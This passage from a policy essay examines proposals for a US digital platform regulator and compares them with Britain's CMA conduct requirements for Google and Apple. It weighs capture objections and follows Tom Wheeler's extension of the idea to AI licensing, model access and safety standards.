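In Britain, the CMA writes the rules for the largest platforms itself and consults companies and the public on its drafts. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it first designates a company as having "strategic market status" in an activity, and can then impose conduct requirements on that activity. The Furman panel had recommended a code of conduct written with stakeholders, as in Open Banking.

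The CMA began investigating Google's search business in January 2025 and designated it on October 10, 2025, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. Three requirements followed in June 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on June 17, requires Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and nondiscriminatory criteria. The third requirement, on data portability, took legal effect the same day. In January 2026 the CMA had also proposed screens that would help people choose another search service, but it did not include them in the June requirements.

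The CMA has required less of Apple so far. It designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms on October 22, 2025. On June 30, 2026, it proposed requiring both companies to let app developers direct users to pay outside the app. On October 20, it proposed opening the iPhone's contactless chip to other developers, including makers of rival digital wallets. As of early December, the CMA's *Apple's mobile platform* listed no final requirement for Apple.

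The portability requirement is a good comparison for the imaginary Facebook code. The CMA's *Data Portability Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that Google must provide tools that let users send their search data directly to other businesses. The CMA published its proposal on January 28, 2026, received 15 submissions and imposed the requirement less than five months later. That is well within the nine months that the council and public comments could take in the US design. But the rule was easy to write because Google could comply with an interface it had already built for European law. The CMA expected the extra cost to Google to be negligible, and two respondents said portability alone would not affect Google's position in search.

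The CMA gave Google some of what it asked for and refused several requests from companies that wanted to use the data. It rejected Datapods' request that the rule cover information Google infers about its users. It also rejected Emerge's requests for data in real time or close to it, and for the removal of a yellow warning sign from the screen where users consent to a transfer. Google asked the CMA to clarify two duties, on keeping the tools running and on giving notice of changes, and it did so.

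This record is poor evidence of capture. The CMA said it wanted to stay consistent with the European rule and avoid a disproportionate burden. Clarifying a duty also benefits companies less than narrowing it does. The CMA published the submissions and its replies, so outsiders can judge its decisions.

Britain has come closer to letting industry draft the rules for app stores. Apple and Google offered voluntary commitments on how they review and rank apps and safeguard data. The CMA consulted on these, obtained improvements and accepted them without formal requirements, but warned that it would impose requirements if they failed. Wheeler and colleagues wanted a similar combination of incentive and failsafe, but with public representatives as joint drafters. In July 2026 the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told the chair of a House of Lords committee that the results would depend on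 effective monitoring and enforcement.

### Objections about capture

Spiwak's main worry about capture was that existing companies would get the industry seats and use them against companies that did not yet exist. Established firms might, for example, choose a technical standard that suited their own systems and was expensive for newcomers. He also expected bitter fights over who got a seat.

Wheeler and colleagues included some safeguards. Small companies could make submissions, public members could oppose the draft, and the agency could amend it. A newcomer would also have no duty to deal until it became systemically important. But none of this gives a future rival a vote. Congress could reserve some of the industry seats for small companies, although they may not want new competitors either. Wheeler and colleagues also did not name anyone to fill the seats, so the fight over them remains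 unresolved.

The public half of the council may also be less independent than it looks. Wheeler and colleagues complained about Washington analysts who serve "often-undisclosed corporate sponsors", but their procedure does not require council members to disclose their funding. A public member from a Google-funded research institute could cast the deciding vote without anyone knowing about the funding. Congress could easily fix this with a disclosure rule and a ban on recent industry funding for public members.

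Spiwak added that looking for commissioners with experience of managing digital businesses would institutionalize the "revolving door" between companies and their regulator. Wheeler's record is mildly reassuring, though one commissioner's conduct is not much of a safeguard. When he was nominated to the FCC, *The New York Times* called him "An Industry Man for the F.C.C." in the headline of an editorial that Spiwak cites, but the FCC later adopted the Open Internet rules under him.

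Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, wrote in an October 2020 tweet quoted by Spiwak that a new, specialized agency "would be MORE likely to be captured", and that a digital regulator might look stronger but would be weaker. The likely reasoning is that officials who deal with the same few companies for years come to depend on them for information and perhaps for their next job, whereas the FTC oversees many industries.

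The agency's subpoenas and its own technical experts would make it less dependent on the companies for information than an unspecialized regulator, which might have to take more of what Google told it on trust. But expertise would not stop commissioners or staff from hoping for a better-paid job at Google. Teachout's objection about careers therefore stands, because Wheeler and colleagues propose no limits on where they could work afterwards.

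*Addressing Big Tech's Market Power* (Lambert, 2022) gives a fuller account of how capture might happen. An antitrust court has the fairly narrow aim of restoring competitive output for the benefit of consumers. A regulator with a broad aim such as "open choices" gives a struggling company an opening to ask for rules that hold back a more efficient rival. Lambert, a law professor at the University of Missouri, was writing about the British model before it had full legal powers, but the argument also applies to the US proposal.

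The British statute now limits this danger somewhat, because it permits only the types of conduct requirement it lists. Wheeler and his colleagues wanted general and flexible duties, so their design is more open to Lambert's objection.

Lambert also contrasted federal judges, who have life tenure, with agency officials, who may want to please a politician, protect their budget or find another job. After *Slaughter*, the commissioners' fixed terms offer little protection from political pressure, and the council can't provide that protection because the agency makes the final decision.

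Lambert's last concern was that permanent oversight brings officials into constant contact with the companies. A rule may be worth a great deal to one platform and cost each consumer very little, so the platform argues its case and consumers do not. The Code Council would counter this with public members who argue the other side every month and staggered terms that keep bringing in new people, though the agency's staff would remain. Congress could also adopt a five-year term for designations, as Britain has for mobile platforms. Antitrust no longer avoids the problem entirely, since Judge Mehta's remedies also require continuing supervision of Google.

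The economist Hal Singer supported a digital agency but objected to the council's role. In a September 2020 tweet, Singer called it "a mistake to allow the tech industry to develop the regulation". The agency could amend a bad draft, but the first draft largely determines what everyone argues about, and busy commissioners may not notice what the council left out.

Wheeler and colleagues could reply that companies know their own systems best and that a code written without them might not work. But the CMA got advice on the portability requirement from Google and its would-be competitors without giving any of them a vote on the draft. That was only one fairly simple rule, and industry drafting may be more useful for detailed technical standards, as it was in Open Banking. Singer's alternative would not require a different agency, because the commissioners could already write a rule themselves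 and invite the council to comment.

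## Extending the idea to AI, in Wheeler's writing and in Congress

In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wheeler argued that AI companies needed the same kind of regulator as the platforms. *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, which he wrote for Brookings, sets out a three-part model. The agency would first identify and measure a risk, because AI in an online game calls for different rules from AI that affects national security. Industry experts and the agency's own specialists would then draft a code of conduct to reduce the risk, and the agency would decide whether the draft was good enough. Finally, the agency would monitor companies and penalize those that broke the code.

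This is close to the 2020 procedure, but without the public representatives who would have filled half the Code Council. Wheeler restored a public role in June 2023, when he wrote in *The three challenges of AI regulation* that industry, civil society and government should draft the codes together. The agency would first publish a report on the problem and possible remedies, which he compared to a "prosecutor's brief", and set a deadline for the draft. That partly meets Singer's objection to letting industry develop the rules, since the drafters would have to respond to the agency's account of the harm. Wheeler did not say how many seats each group would get.

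### What changes when the product is a model

Wheeler's book *Techlash* (2023) compares today's technology companies to the industrial barons of the Gilded Age, who made their own rules until the government stepped in. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a Lawfare podcast, he told Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024) that AI had made his thinking more urgent but had not changed it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asked why Wheeler called the older regulatory system "sclerotic" when technology had perhaps changed even more between the late 19th century and 1960 than it was changing now. Wheeler agreed that much had changed in that period, but said it had happened more slowly. He said the telephone took 125 years to reach a billion people, while Android took less than six.

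The telephone comparison exaggerates the difference, because phone companies had to string wires to each house, while Android spread over existing networks. But Wheeler only needs to show that a product can reach most of its users before a regulator finishes a rule, and ChatGPT, which gained over 100 million users in two months, is a good example.

Wheeler did not think every harm from AI needed a new agency, because existing regulators can already pursue fraud and discrimination, which are illegal with or without AI. But Congress had never properly dealt with the platforms' use of personal data, their market power or the misinformation they spread, and he expected AI to make all three worse. For unforeseen harms, he relied on the duty of care, supported by rules on transparency and safety. These rules would, for example, give outside researchers access to models and require companies to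 tell people when they were talking to an AI.

The duty of care is harder to apply to a model than to a platform. Facebook runs its own service, so a regulator knows whom to hold responsible. A model's developer may sell access to thousands of other companies, or publish the model for anyone to alter. If a medical app built on someone else's model gives dangerous advice, the duty could fall on the developer, the app's maker or the hospital that bought the app. By the reasoning of the Buick case, the app's maker could not simply blame its supplier. But Buick could have inspected the wheel, and Wheeler notes that even AI developers often can't know exactly what a model is doing. He does not explain how to divide the duty among these organizations.

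### The dispute over licensing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to withdraw the license from a company that broke its safety standards. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, soon made a similar proposal. Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), because he wanted the agency and the standards but not the license.

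Wheeler had run licensing at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses once carried expectations about fairness, competition and a diversity of voices. Broadcasters gradually got these expectations weakened or removed, but kept their licenses and the protection from competitors. He expected the same to happen with AI licenses. A newcomer would need approval from a government office before it could compete for customers, and large companies could use their political influence on that office.

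Wheeler also thought licensing impractical because anyone can download and modify an open model, such as Meta's Llama. He compared this to pirate radio. One station the FCC shut down while he was chairman consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

The argument about newcomers is the stronger of the two, because anyone hoping to compete with OpenAI's best models would eventually cross Altman's threshold and need a license. The pirate-radio argument also counts against Wheeler's codes, because an agency can't enforce a code against someone running a modified model if it can't find them. The codes would at least apply to small models, which Altman's license would not cover.

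Wheeler's favorite example of a good standard was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet FCC criteria. The standard limited the toy's interference with other devices and left its design to the manufacturer. But certifying a device before it goes on sale is a form of prior approval. Certification doesn't create a privileged group of companies, because any product that passes the test can be sold. A regulator could approve AI models the same way if it had an equally reliable test, but measuring radio interference is much easier than showing that a model is safe.

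Approval before release makes most sense for models whose first failure could be catastrophic. Wheeler was willing to require safety testing of the most powerful models, but he wanted most regulation to deal with harmful results. He expected AI's practical effects to matter "long before the hypothetical apocalypse". Someone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely or closer than Wheeler did has good reason to prefer Altman's license, despite its effect on competition.

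### One new agency or stronger old ones

Alex Engler's 2023 proposal, also published by Brookings, would instead strengthen the existing agencies by giving them new powers to investigate and regulate algorithms that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Rozenshtein similarly argued to Wheeler that AI is useful for almost everything the government oversees, and that there is no Department of Computers. He also thought that a gridlocked Congress might find it easier to improve several agencies than to create one.

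Wheeler agreed that the Food and Drug Administration should handle AI in medical devices and road-safety regulators should handle it in cars. The new agency would lend them its experts. But he did not think decisions by separate agencies would add up to a national policy, and he doubted that old agencies could change their habits. At the FCC he had worked under a 1934 law that Congress last overhauled in 1996, when, as he put it, the internet was AOL.

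The two plans suit different problems. A medical regulator would judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI agency would. But a developer releases a general-purpose model before anyone knows all its uses, and no existing agency is an obvious choice to examine it then. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, and Chris Lewis, who heads Public Knowledge, also preferred a new agency, though a fairly narrow one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists*.

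Rozenshtein's question about staffing was harder to answer, because AI companies pay some engineers millions of dollars. Wheeler said the government had to try and should make a specific effort to attract and pay experts. He pointed out that a government program had sequenced the human genome. That is an encouraging example of public science, but a regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees.

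### Access to computing power and models

Wheeler has written more about market power in his later work. At a Brookings panel on December 8, 2025, he said that three companies controlled "two-thirds of all the cloud compute capacity in the United States", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The article's subheading gives the figure instead as two-thirds of "AI compute", a different claim, since cloud data centers also run ordinary websites and business software.

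In *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler describes AI as a stack of four layers, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can hold back competitors in the layers above. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the example of Windsurf, a coding tool that used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, cut off Windsurf's access in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it.

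Ramzanali and Wheeler would extend the duty to deal to model providers. A provider could not discriminate unfairly in price, speed or quality, or drop a customer for competing with it. It also could not use its customers' data to copy their products.

Whether this duty should apply depends on how easily a developer can switch models. Wheeler reports in *From open internet to open intelligence* that closed models, which their owners don't publish, have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. But several companies compete to sell closed models, and Cursor, another coding tool, lets its users choose among many of them. Wheeler also wrote in February 2026 that models were starting to become commodities. That weakens the case for calling any one provider a bottleneck. He replies that falling profits on models push their owners into applications, where they have more reason to disadvantage the independent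 developers who depend on their models. Windsurf's experience supports his point about motive, but it doesn't show that a developer who loses one supplier can't find another.

Wheeler wanted the agency to secure open access first, then turn to safety tests, audits and consumer protection. He reasoned that nobody can audit a system they can't see or test. But auditors and competitors need different access, and an agency could inspect a model without making its owner sell to rivals. His access rule also has an exception for safety and national security, so someone would have to judge a model's safety before deciding who could use it. This order is a surprising change from 2020, when he and his colleagues wanted rules on both duties in place before any harm occurred.

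### Industry's offers to set standards

If AI companies write safety standards together, they may also find ways to avoid competing. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Levin asked the government to state publicly that antitrust law permits cooperation on safety, provided that companies don't share prices or business plans. In 2014 the FTC and the DOJ had given companies similar reassurance about sharing information on cyberattacks. Wheeler and Levin wanted a supervised process that included civil society, with penalties for companies that fell short.

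By 2026 the industry was proposing something similar. In June, Google's president of global affairs suggested an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to set safety standards for the most advanced models (Walker 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). The body would also verify independent audits, but the audits would be voluntary. At the G7 summit that month, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body.

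Wheeler responded in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), where he asked for governments and civil society to be included and for the standards to be binding. He cited the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering work because countries that ignore them risk a financial blacklist. The comparison is useful for thinking about enforcement, but the task force sets rules for governments, while an AI standards body would set rules for the companies helping to write them.

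He has been just as critical of voluntary arrangements in Washington. In March 2026 he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the DOJ, complained in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that the Trump administration had listed AI's harms but ignored the few companies whose decisions caused them. They again called for an expert federal agency. In October, Wheeler objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that an AI accord Trump had announced left companies free to define their own oversight.

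### The Digital Platform Commission Act

*A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) counts more than 20 works that propose a new digital regulator or analyze such proposals. The bill closest to the 2020 plan is the Digital Platform Commission Act, which Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced in 2022. He and Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a new version, the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, two days after Altman's testimony, but that bill is now defunct.

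| | 2020 proposal | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | 3, at most 2 from one party | 5, at most 3 from one party |
| Code Council | Half industry, half public | 6 from platforms, 6 public-interest and academic members, 6 technical experts |
| Time to draft a code | Up to 6 months | 180 to 360 days |
| Public comments | Up to 3 months | 45 to 90 days |
| Duties of care and to deal | Binding law | Guidance to the commission |
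| Role in mergers | Advises the FTC and the DOJ | Gives advice that both must weigh heavily |

The bill shares so many terms with the 2020 paper, including "Code Council", "behavioral code" and "systemically important", that a connection seems likely. But Public Knowledge also credits Feld's earlier work. One of the bill's tests for a systemically important platform is the harm it can do to someone by excluding them, which closely resembles Feld's "cost of exclusion".

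The sponsors treated the two duties more cautiously than Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman had. The duties appear only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that binds no company, and the commission would have to turn them into rules "insofar as those principles are relevant and practical". Elsewhere the bill gives the commission clear authority, for example by requiring it to define which platforms have significant nationwide effects. After *Loper Bright*, such an instruction is much safer in court than a general statement about duties.

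Platforms would have a third of the council's seats, too few to block a recommendation alone. The other members could not have a significant financial interest in the companies, though the commission could waive this rule for small interests if it published a notice. The rule largely fills a gap in the 2020 plan, which did not say who funds the public members.

But start-ups could find it hard to get a seat on the council. At least three of the six platform seats would go to systemically important companies or their associations. Small businesses might not qualify for the other three, because the bill's definition of a digital platform leaves them out. The conflict-of-interest rules would probably keep their owners out of the remaining twelve seats. Spiwak's fear that established firms would use the council against newcomers applies even more to this bill than to the 2020 plan.

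The procedure is also slower. Wheeler told Frazier and Rozenshtein that the bill attempted a "new iteration of administrative procedure", better suited to fast-moving technology. Yet the council would have to wait 180 days before voting on even an urgent code. The council's work and the public comments could take 15 months, and the commission would then still have to issue the rule under the ordinary Administrative Procedure Act. The commission could avoid the council by writing a rule itself.

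The commission could fine a platform up to 15% of its annual global revenue for knowing violations. Its authorized budget would be $100 million in the first year, rising to $500 million a year from 2027. The FTC and the DOJ could use its advice to block an acquisition even if the deal did not break antitrust law. This goes well beyond the advisory role proposed in 2020.

The 2023 version extended the bill to AI. It covers services whose content comes mainly from "algorithmic processes", a term that includes machine learning. One of the commission's purposes would be to ensure that these processes are fair, transparent and safe. For systemically important platforms, the commission would consider rules on audits, explanations of how algorithms work, and public assessments of the risk from harmful content.

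ChatGPT would almost certainly count as a digital platform under this definition, but it might not face the stricter rules for systemically important platforms. Those platforms must have "significant engagement among users", and the bill's examples are groups and shared posts, whereas people mostly use a chatbot alone. The commission could still write general safety rules for ChatGPT. The sponsors seem to have added AI to a bill designed for social networks without adjusting the test for systemic importance.

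### Licenses for platforms and a regulator inside Commerce

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed the kind of licensing that Wheeler rejected. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, also introduced in 2023, would require dominant platforms to hold a federal license, which the new commission could revoke for repeated serious violations. Wheeler's objection to licenses is weaker here because small companies could enter the market without one. The threat of revocation may not be very credible, though, since closing a service that millions of people use would also harm those users.

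Both 2023 bills relied on a commission with members from both parties. Reed Hundt, another former FCC chairman, warned in *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (2026) that recent Supreme Court rulings threaten this structure, which he thinks an AI law would need. The text of the Bennet bill, for example, does not limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners and sets a quorum of three, so a president could dismiss both members from the other party and leave the commission able to act.

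Three proposals from late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would put an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. Before *Slaughter*, this would have been a major departure from the independent agency that Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman wanted. The difference is smaller now that the president can control either kind of body. But a commission normally has minority-party members who can vote against a decision and explain why in public, and an office under the Commerce secretary would have none.
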